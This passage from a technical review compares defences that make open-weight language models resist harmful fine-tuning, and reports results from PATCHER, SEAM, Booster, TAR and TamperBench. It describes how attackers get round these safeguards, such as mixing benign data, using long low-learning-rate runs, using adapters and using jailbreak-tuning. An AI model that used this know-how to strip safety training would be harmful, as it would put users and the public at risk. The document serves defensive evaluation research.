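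The four baselines were TAR, Booster (which simulates a single attack step), Vaccine (which trains a model to withstand shifts in its activations) and ordinary safety training on the same refusals. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 20.9% for PATCHER, 51.1% for ordinary safety training, 54.9% for Booster, 64.3% for Vaccine and 88.1% for TAR.

The TAR figure is weak evidence of how well TAR works, because TAR got only 250 updates, while ordinary safety training got 15,000 updates on refusals. TAR also started from a model that had never learned to refuse, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had started from one that had. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers ran out of memory, so they tested the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. That model beat ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of requests and lost on the third. PATCHER did better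 than both on all three, though an attacker still succeeded with 56.4% of AdvBench requests.

PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training shrinks when the attack differs from the simulated one. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, on the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Test attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, BeaverTails, rate $10^{-5}$ (as simulated) | 51.1 | 20.9 |
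| Harmful data from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful data from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| Learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| DPO loss ($\beta = 0.5$), then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| 200 steps of unlearning refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| Adapter of rank 32, rate $10^{-5}$ | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Adapter of rank 128, rate $10^{-5}$ | 8.9 | 10.3 |
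| Adapter of rank 32, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Adapter of rank 128, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 73.9 | 63.3 |

At the lower learning rate, the adapter attacks were too weak to show a difference between the methods. At the higher rate they broke both methods, and PATCHER's lead fell from about 30 points to 7 and 11. The higher learning rate explains part of this drop, since full fine-tuning at the same rate also cut the lead to about 16 points. An attacker who tries a few common settings can therefore expect to succeed with more than 60% of requests. The researchers suggest adding simulated attackers with other learning rates, optimisers and losses, the same patching strategy TAR used.

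The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on the judge. The main figures count a response as harmful when the language model Qwen3-Max gives it the highest of five scores. The researchers re-scored the main test with four other language models. PATCHER still had the lowest average with all four, but its lead over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 points instead of 30. A student labelled 650 responses by hand and marked 137 of them as harmful, while Qwen3-Max marked 139, which supports the main judge. But only one person labelled them, and the paper has no matching check for the other four judges. I would treat the 30-point lead as an upper estimate.

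### A network that produces malicious adapters

Simulated fine-tuning follows a fixed recipe, so the defender may learn to withstand only that recipe. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaces the fixed recipe with an adversary network that learns to attack. The network takes the activations that a layer of the defended model produces on a harmful prompt and outputs the two thin matrices of an adapter for that layer.

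Training alternates between the adversary and the defender. The adversary's phase freezes the defended model and trains the network until its adapters make the model prefer harmful answers to refusals. The defender's phase freezes the network and trains the model to prefer refusals with the malicious adapters in place. The defender's changes are also an adapter, of rank 16. A retain loss, measured with the malicious adapters removed, keeps the model useful.

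Producing an attack takes one pass through the network and no fine-tuning steps. The whole attack is also differentiable, so the defender's gradient can include how the adapter changes when the defended weights change, which the first-order approximation leaves out.

However, the defender is trained to account for the adversary network's response, and real attackers use gradient descent. The network is stronger than they are in one respect, since it can tailor a new adapter to each prompt while a fine-tuned model needs one change that works for every prompt. But it makes only a single low-rank change, while full fine-tuning can alter every weight over thousands of steps. Sanyal and colleagues describe an attacker with no fixed algorithm or budget, but training against one network can't cover everything such an attacker might do.

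Sanyal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on a data mixture that was one-fifth harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful outputs afterwards was 38.1% for ordinary safety training, 28.5% for TAR, 8.8% for Booster and 5.9% for AntiDote. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the shares were 44.2%, 33.0%, 13.5% and 9.8%, in the same order. Booster's share was slightly lower than AntiDote's on Aya-8B (9.6% against 9.8%) and clearly lower after fine-tuning on mathematics problems (6.5% against 8.8%), although Sanyal and colleagues say that AntiDote consistently has the lowest harmful score.

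They also report good results across 52 attacks, but many of these use prompts, such as role-playing or adversarial suffixes, rather than fine-tuning.

### Setting harmful and benign gradients against each other

The less compute-intensive defences account for only the very start of an attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) proposes SEAM, a method meant to make fine-tuning steps towards harmful answers damage the model's general ability.

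Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the benign loss, which is the next-token loss on ordinary instructions. An attacker's first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. For a small step, a loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the movement, so

$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta \, \lVert g_h \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx -\eta \; g_h \cdot g_b.$$

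If the inner product is negative, the benign loss rises as the harmful loss falls. Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_h = (3, 4)$, $g_b = (-4, -2)$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The squared length of $g_h$ is 25, so the harmful loss falls by 0.25. The inner product is $-12 - 8 = -20$, so the benign loss rises by 0.20.

SEAM trains the model towards this situation by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta \, \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}.$$

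The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and about −0.89 in the example. The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely before the attack starts, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The refusal loss trains the model on refusals to the same harmful prompts and keeps the rest of the training from ruining the model. Without it, general performance fell almost to the level of random guessing before any attack.

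Minimising the cosine term requires the gradient of a quantity made of gradients, and therefore the Hessian. SEAM avoids computing the Hessian by nudging the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measuring how a gradient changes:

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta) \, v \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

This takes one extra gradient for the harmful loss and one for the benign loss, but the cosine term still roughly tripled training time.

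### Why the first step doesn't settle the hundredth

SEAM's cosine term uses the two gradients at the released weights. After the first step the attacker is somewhere else, where both gradients may be different. For small steps, the total change in the benign loss over $K$ steps is approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_h(\theta_k) \cdot g_b(\theta_k),$$

and the cosine term controls only the sign of the first item in the sum.

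For example, suppose that $g_h$ starts at $(5, 1)$ and $g_b$ stays at $(-1, 1)$. The inner product is −4, so the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the benign loss by 0.04. Suppose also that the harmful loss curves sharply along the first weight, so that the 5 halves with every step, and is almost linear along the second, so that the 1 barely changes. The conflict along the first weight soon ends, after raising the benign loss by 0.10 in total. Along the second weight the gradients agree, and each step lowers the benign loss by about 0.01. By the hundredth step the benign loss is about 0.9 below where it started, so the attacker has passed through the trap and improved the model at both tasks.

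An attacker can also avoid the damage on the first step by training on harmful and benign text together. In the earlier example, the two gradients sum to $(-1, 2)$. A step along this sum lowers the harmful loss by 0.05, a fifth of the progress from training on harmful text alone, but leaves the benign loss unchanged, so general ability doesn't suffer. To rule this out, the defender would need the two gradients to point in exactly opposite directions.

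Wang and colleagues tested mixed data on Llama-2-7B. When 20% of the data was harmful, the harmfulness score (an average from a classifier that rates the answers) reached 76.6% for the ordinary model and 9.5% for SEAM. SEAM's general ability, averaged over four benchmarks, was 50.8%, almost the same as before the attack, so the model had not self-destructed. It stayed fairly safe because the harmful training had little effect. The experiment doesn't show what a longer run would do.

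Attacks that trained only on harmful data used 1,000 examples and 250 steps by default. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general ability is above 30%. No attack in their main set met both conditions. In a separate test, they trained SEAM on seven of BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm and attacked it with data from the other seven.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary model (%) | Harmfulness, SEAM (%) | General ability, SEAM (%) |
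|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At high learning rates, the model does self-destruct under attack. The cosine term causes this, since a version trained without it kept its general ability. But the attack with the lowest learning rate worked best. It just met Wang and colleagues' definition of compromising the model, and it left general ability nearly intact. An obvious next attack would keep that learning rate and run for thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving capabilities.

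### Booster and the loss after one step

Instead of making the first harmful step costly, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, try to make it useless. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \Big[ L_h(\theta) - L_h\Big(\theta - \alpha \frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert}\Big) \Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the harmful loss falls when the attacker takes one step of length $\alpha$ straight downhill. If $c$ is the curvature in that direction, the fall is approximately

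$$\alpha \lVert g_h \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2} \alpha^2 c.$$

With $g_h = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first term is 0.5. Training can lower the total by shrinking the gradient, which puts the model on a plateau, or by raising the curvature, which makes the step overshoot. Neither does much to stop attackers who set their own learning rate.

Each update requires three gradients: one on refusals, one on harmful answers at the current weights, and one on harmful answers after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which introduces little error here. The simulated step follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so a small change in its direction barely affects how far the loss falls. Metz and colleagues noted the same effect for followers close to a best response.

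However, the step is a best response only among steps of length $\alpha$. Booster's training covers the harmful loss at the released weights and a short distance away, but a real attack soon moves the weights farther than that. In PATCHER's tests, Booster was no better than ordinary safety training after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data uploaded by customers, some of it harmful. This setting is easier to defend than an open-weight release because the company runs the training and can keep the learning rate low and the run short, while an open-weight developer has no such control. In the company's setting, Booster cut the average harmful score by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine and 20.08% compared with RepNoise.

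Simulating only one attack step doesn't necessarily save compute. Over 15,000 updates, Booster, which simulates one step, computes 45,000 gradients, while PATCHER computes about 34,500, including those for its 300-step attacks, because it runs the attacks rarely. In PATCHER's experiments, ordinary safety training took 1 hour, PATCHER took 2.25 hours and Booster took 3.32 hours.

### RepNoise, a defence without an attacker

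RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising* (2024), simulates no attack at all. It tries to remove what an attacker would build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its loss as having three parts, which can be written as

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - a \, L_h + b \, D(\text{activations on harmful text}, \ \text{random noise}).$$

The first part preserves performance on harmless tasks, and the second makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. In the third, $D$ measures how far the distribution of activations on harmful text is from Gaussian noise. If $D$ reached zero, the two distributions would match and the activations would ideally carry no usable information about the text. Training applies the second part at each layer, because the model could otherwise get worse at predicting harmful text by changing only its last few layers,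 leaving the information intact in the earlier layers. In *Representation Noising*, the defence was less effective without this layer-by-layer loss.

The loss measures only the model as released, but Huang and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning can reshape the activations again. TAR's random mapping has a similar aim, and fine-tuning undid most of its effect when it was the only defence. Training for longer doesn't fix the problem either, since a RepNoise model trained with more passes over the same data was easy to attack. The number of harmful examples, however, had a large effect on how well the defence worked.

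### Comparing the costs and results

The results below come from different attackers, request sets and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For example, Sanyal and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B protected with Booster gave harmful outputs 8.8% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful, while PATCHER reports attack success rates of 49% to 93% for Booster on Llama-3-8B.

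| Defence | What it simulates | Attack steps | Training cost | Reported result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | Full fine-tuning, with each attack serving 1,000 updates | 300 | 2.25 times ordinary safety training | 20.9% attack success, against 51.1% for ordinary safety training; above 60% at a higher learning rate |
| AntiDote | An adapter from an adversary network | None; one pass through the network | 73.6 GB of memory for a 12-billion-weight model, against 82.5 GB for Booster | 5.9% harmful outputs on Llama-3.1-8B, against 38.1% for ordinary safety training |
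| SEAM | The direction of the first harmful step | None; two small nudges to the weights | About three times the same training without the cosine term | On unseen categories, 0% harmfulness with general ability lost at the highest rate, 11.7% with ability intact at the lowest |
| Booster | One downhill step of fixed length | 1 | 3.32 times ordinary safety training | Up to 20.08% less harmful than RepNoise in a fine-tuning service; 54.9% attack success in PATCHER's main test |
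| RepNoise | Nothing | 0 | No attack steps, but many harmful examples | 37.5% harmful outputs in AntiDote's test on Llama-3.1-8B, against 38.1% for ordinary safety training |

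## Checking what the safeguard costs honest users

A defence that just damages the model can score very well on the tests described so far. A ruined model scores about 25% on WMDP, and it also does well on refusal tests, because gibberish doesn't fulfil a harmful request. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, for example, the judge scores irrelevant answers below the maximum, so they count as safe.

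In PATCHER, $\alpha$ is the share of the loss that comes from the attacked weights. As the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 1, the attack success rate after fine-tuning fell steadily. But at $\alpha = 1$ the loss ignores the released weights, and training sometimes became so unstable that the model gave incoherent answers. The researchers chose 0.5, but a developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have picked 1.

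To check whether the safeguard has damaged the model for honest users, a developer has to test the defended and undefended models on the same harmless tasks before any attack, and choose tasks that a broken model would fail.

### The cost in general accuracy

Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduces a model's general performance, leaving out the subjects closest to the blocked one. The table gives accuracy in percent before any attack.

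| Blocked domain | No defence | RMU | TAR | Points lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 | 7.5 |

TAR lowers scores by 10.6 points on average, while RMU, which fine-tuning easily undoes, lowers them by at most 1.5. Random guessing would score 25%, so the biosecurity defence removed 30% of the original model's margin above guessing.

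More than half of the general accuracy lost to the biosecurity safeguard comes from random mapping, the unlearning stage that precedes the simulated attacks. Random mapping alone lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and the simulated attacks alone lowered it by 4.8, which together nearly equal the full loss of 12.6. Since random mapping adds almost nothing to the model's resistance to fine-tuning attacks, a developer could try starting from RMU instead.

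When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 1 to 4, resistance rose by 4.7 points, but general accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Most of the resistance came from adding simulated attacks at a weight of 1 to random mapping, which lowered post-attack accuracy by about 22 points. This also raised general accuracy from 59.7% to 62.5%, probably because the retain loss repaired some of the damage from the first stage. On these figures, a weight of 1 looks like the better choice for most releases.

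The refusal version of TAR lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, while representation rerouting lowered the same model's score only to 8.0. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the model's abilities largely preserved because 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models. They leave a full study of the decline to future work.

### Tasks that need a written answer

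In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released biosecurity models on a wider set of tasks. They found much worse damage than the 10-point loss on MMLU, which suggests a model that is somewhat less knowledgeable but still works. These are their results for the second released model, which Tamirisa and colleagues had retrained on cleaned data.

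| Benchmark | Task | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four letters | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems in words | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Solve harder mathematics problems | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Reason through 23 kinds of difficult task | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Complete a computer program | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer truthfully and informatively | 44.2 | 31.6 |
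| MT-Bench (out of 10) | Hold a conversation | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The MMLU result agrees with TAR's own, but the defended model can hardly do school mathematics any more. Qi and colleagues traced the low scores to outputs that were often nonsensical, and noted that Booster had reported the same collapse in TAR's released models.

MMLU probably didn't detect the collapse because of how it is scored. The testing program shows the model a question and compares the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can score well as long as it still ranks the right letter first. A solution to a mathematics problem may take a hundred tokens, and each one depends on those before it. If a model had a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, it would get through a hundred tokens without one only 13% of the time.

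Some of the drop in GSM8K scores could come from formatting, because the scoring program looks for the final answer after a fixed symbol and marks a correct solution wrong if the symbol is missing. But formatting can't explain nonsensical text or the losses on benchmarks with other answer formats.

The table also shows TAR's best results, because Qi and colleagues ran each benchmark with and without a marker that tells the model where the text begins, and reported the better score. With the marker, the defended model scored 0.1% on GSM8K, 0.2% on BBH and 0% on HumanEval. Without it, the MT-Bench score fell from 5.3 to 2.3. No single format produces all the scores in the table, so a user would have to know which format suits each task. The undefended model's scores changed far less, by about 6 points at most. MMLU didn't reveal this problem either, since the defended model's score moved by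 only 0.3 points.

### Harmless questions about the blocked subject

Tamirisa and colleagues left out the MMLU subjects closest to the blocked subject, so their figure for general accuracy doesn't measure how the safeguard affected ordinary biology questions. To test this, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none asked for anything useful for a weapon.

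Qi and colleagues measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so it is low when GPT-2 finds the text easy to predict. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 26% per token. For the second TAR model it was 16.4, or about 6% per token. Perplexity doesn't measure correctness, so a fluent falsehood would score well. However, the examples they give of the defended model's answers are garbled.

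The first released model did much better on this test, with a perplexity of 5.0. Its retain set still contained the biology text that Tamirisa and colleagues later removed. That text weakened the block on hazardous knowledge, but it probably also helped preserve the model's performance on ordinary biology, since the retain loss preserves performance only on the kinds of text in the retain set. A developer could try adding harmless biology back, but would have to decide passage by passage what counts as harmless, and then check that the block still works.

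### Damage to existing refusals

When Tamirisa and colleagues blocked biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had refusal training, the change made the model more likely to help with other harmful requests. The share it fulfilled rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on Sorry-Bench, a set of 450 harmful instructions, and from 4.3% to 18.8% on HEx-PHI, a set of 330. The first released model fulfilled even more, at 58.3% and 29.9% respectively.

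Qi and colleagues suggest that the training made the model forget some of its refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data can do. The true effect may be larger than these figures, because they are the lower of the results for the two prompt formats and any garbled harmful answer would probably have counted as safe.

This affects honest users as well as potential victims. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on the defended model might expect it to be safer than the original in every respect and drop its own filters. A developer should therefore rerun the tests for every existing safeguard after adding a new one, and could include refusals in the retain set.

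### Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose

Many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them, so a defence that blocks all fine-tuning would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights. To test whether TAR has this problem, Tamirisa and colleagues trained two TAR models on economics texts and measured their accuracy on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects and on the WMDP questions for the blocked domain.

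| Model | Economics, before and after (%) | Blocked domain, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | 59.7 → 64.7 | 28.1 → 30.1 |
| TAR, chemical security | 58.6 → 62.8 | 28.4 → 27.5 |

Both models improved by about 5 points, and neither recovered much hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't stop all learning, but the experiment used a low learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-6}$, at which the biosecurity defence largely failed against hazardous text. We can't tell whether honest users could fine-tune at the higher rates where the defence does hold. Fine-tuning may also have partly restored economics knowledge that the defence had removed, and the experiment has no undefended model for comparison. Because the test is multiple choice, a model could improve on it and still be unable to write a paragraph about inflation.

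### When honest data overlaps the forget set

Economics is far from anything TAR was trained to block, so a user whose data is closer to the forget set could get a very different result. When TAR withstands an attack, the model's general accuracy also falls. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, which is fair if the attacker needs a capable model.

A fine-tuning run has the same effect on the weights whatever the user's intentions. Suppose a university department fine-tunes the defended model on published papers to help its students with cell biology. TAR's simulated attackers trained on passages about cellular biology and on a public biology dataset, so the department's run would closely resemble an attack. In one such attack, the loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps. The department would probably end up with a worse model than it downloaded, and it couldn't tell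 why from the training output.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that honest users must keep forget-set data out of their training data or risk a model that performs poorly. They say this could make the method harder to use. The department can't follow that advice and still train on its own subject. Other users might not know that the advice applies to them. A hospital's notes or a large collection of web pages will contain some biology, and users would need the forget set, or a classifier trained on it, to find that text. For chemical security, the forget set is private, so users can't check their data against it.

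To find out how much overlap is too much, a developer could fine-tune the defended and undefended models on harmless text with, say, 1%, 5% and 20% forget-set text mixed in. The written tasks that exposed TAR's collapse would measure the damage better than MMLU. The developer could then continue each run on harmless text alone to see whether further training can repair it.

An attacker is better placed than the department to avoid the collapse, because he expects the safeguard to resist fine-tuning and will try other settings, such as the adapters that largely defeated the biosecurity defence. If the department also happened to use an adapter, it might get a working model, but it could also unknowingly remove the safeguard and then share the unprotected model.

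### PATCHER after fine-tuning on mixed data

A defended model can avoid collapse when an honest user's data contains some harmful text. PATCHER trains the attacked model to keep refusing rather than to fail. Its main test resembles honest use with contaminated data, since 800 of the 1,000 training examples are school mathematics problems. After full fine-tuning on this mixture, the defended model scored 29.6% on GSM8K, and across datasets of different sizes its accuracy stayed close to that of a model with ordinary safety training. GSM8K requires written answers, so these results are stronger evidence that the model still works than multiple-choice scores would be.

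Users who fine-tune with adapters may benefit less from fine-tuning. At the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$, PATCHER's GSM8K accuracy was 16.6% with a rank-32 adapter and 20.0% with a rank-128 adapter. The researchers suggest that a model trained to be insensitive to limited changes in its weights may not learn enough from a low-rank update. They report a larger drop for Booster. Some of the shortfall may arise because adapters learn slowly at such a low rate. These settings were also too weak for the harmful fine-tuning to succeed often.

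The researchers also replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions or programming tasks, and tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Defence | MMLU, general instructions | MMLU, programming | IFEval, general instructions | IFEval, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 35.7 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
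| Booster | 14.6 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| TAR | 27.7 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| PATCHER | 41.9 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

PATCHER has the best MMLU scores, but after training on the programming data they are only about 5 points above guessing. Booster scores well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable, not just wrong. TAR does best on IFEval, perhaps because it had only 250 updates and so changed the model less, but it also fulfilled the largest number of harmful requests in the main test. The table has no scores for the model before any safety training, so the defences can be ranked, but we can't tell how much each one reduced the model's usefulness.

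## Comparing safeguards under a common test

Developers can't rank TAR, Booster and PATCHER from the papers that introduced them, because each team chose its own model, attack data, attack length and judge. Comparing each defence with ordinary safety training in the same paper doesn't solve this. Booster did far better than ordinary safety training in AntiDote's tests but slightly worse in PATCHER's, even though one-fifth of the attack data was harmful in both.

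Two frameworks from 2026 compare safeguards by running the same attacks and measurements on many models. TamperBench tests whether refusals survive the attacks, and TamperTest tests whether hazardous knowledge stays hidden.

### Claimed and independently measured durability

How much harmful fine-tuning a safeguard withstands depends on who tests it. Casper and colleagues report in a March 2026 review that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and standard fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards failed within dozens. The defences that lasted longer tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

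Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. The review reports the claims in examples and the independent findings in steps, and each step uses a batch of examples. One of TAR's 500-step test attacks, with 64 examples per batch, uses 32,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 preprint of the review for the same comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much wider.

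The units can't explain all of it, since safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering often fail against another. A claim about durability is only useful if it includes the number of steps, the batch size, the learning rate and the kind of fine-tuning.

### How TamperBench searches for attacks

TamperBench lets the attacker search for good settings. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by each defence's developers. The defences were TAR, representation rerouting, its extension Triplet (also called CRL), and LAT and ReFAT, which both train against disturbances inside the model.

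They attacked the models in nine ways:

- Two attacks fine-tune on harmless book text, one with all the weights and one with a LoRA adapter. They represent users who weaken a safeguard by accident.
- Three fine-tune on harmful answers, using all the weights, an adapter, or a French translation of the data.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes on harmful requests and answers that contain added wording meant to encourage compliance. The variants are called backdoor, style modulation and competing objectives.
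- One acts on the model's internal representations and leaves the weights unchanged.

Other researchers developed jailbreak-tuning to get past the moderation on commercial fine-tuning services, so they hid a small amount of harmful data among harmless examples. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data because an open-weight attacker has no moderator to deceive.

A search program ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each model. It varied the learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, the number of steps between 16 and 1,024, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for adapters, the rank. That comes to 6,720 fine-tuning runs for the 21 models. The ninth attack used fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much computation.

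StrongREJECT measures harmfulness by scoring each answer from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and its answer was specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues discarded any of the 40 trials in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its starting value, and reported the most harmful of the rest. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and the model has to write out its reasoning before answering.

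This is close to the capability-constrained attack success rate of Muhamed and colleagues, with the threshold set at 90% of each model's starting score. Without the threshold, the search sometimes selected attacks that severely reduced the model's capabilities. The most harmful full fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The reported scores probably understate what an attacker could achieve. The program searches only for harmfulness, and the researchers apply the capability limit afterwards, so the program can use many of its 40 trials on settings that the limit excludes. The limit is also imprecise, because they tested capability on only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that starts at 45%, a relative drop of 10% is about six fewer correct answers.

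### The most damaging attacks

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. The table gives each harmful fine-tuning attack's average over all the models.

| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful data, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful data, LoRA adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
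| Harmful data in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The top three are close together. A developer who could tune the settings of only one attack would lose little, on average, by choosing an ordinary LoRA attack. However, most of these models had no special defence, and a defended model might respond differently.

Every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under its worst attack. Smaller trials suggest that larger models aren't more resistant. Under a LoRA attack using 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

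A lower StrongREJECT score doesn't always mean that a safeguard survived. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. A defence that makes a model less capable can lower its score in the same way.

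### How the defences ranked

None of the five defended models withstood the full set of attacks. Triplet averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It helped against accidental damage, lowering the average after fine-tuning on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26. The paper's 2026 ICLR workshop abstract, also titled *TamperBench*, calls Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense", but the later version of the paper reports only partial improvement.

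TAR did best on harmfulness. Its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and between about 9% and 13% for the other four defences.

But TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while Triplet and the undefended model scored about 45%. TAR gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When a language model graded the responses and accepted answers without a letter, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss came from wrong answers rather than missing letters. The loss is also much larger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues found on the original MMLU, which fits the earlier evidence that TAR does worst when it has to write.

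The capability limit does not reflect how little use the TAR model is to an attacker. After an attack, the TAR model meets the limit if it still scores about 16% on MMLU-Pro, whereas the undefended model must still score about 40%. An attacker who needs a model that scores 40% would download the undefended Llama instead of attacking TAR.

The size of TAR's advantage also depends on the judge. The scores above come from GPT-4o-mini. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a version of Gemma trained for the purpose, the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR, 0.70 for Triplet and 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR reduces harmfulness under both judges, but it appears far more effective under Gemma.

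### Re-running seven defences

Released weights show how a defence performed on one model. To see whether the defences work more generally, Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, usually with the default settings from the original papers.

TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Booster is the only other defence in this set that simulates fine-tuning. Its scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were within 0.04 of the undefended model's, as were those of Triplet, RSN-Tune and SDD. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers still reached an average of at least 0.70. TAR therefore did slightly better than Booster, but on only one of the three models.

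The re-runs could have caused some of these failures. The team found no evidence that their version of RSN-Tune worked even against harmless fine-tuning, though the original code gave no benefit in their tests either. Training on the same data without CTRL also damaged the model's general ability, so the data or the training settings may be the cause.

Both defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful, then searched for the best defence settings. With those settings, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher.

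This helps explain how a defence can do well in its own paper and badly in TamperBench. The weakened attack resembles fine-tuning through a company's service, which is the setting Booster was designed for, and Booster can work there. But an attacker who has the model's weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute the data.

### TamperTest and the area under an attack

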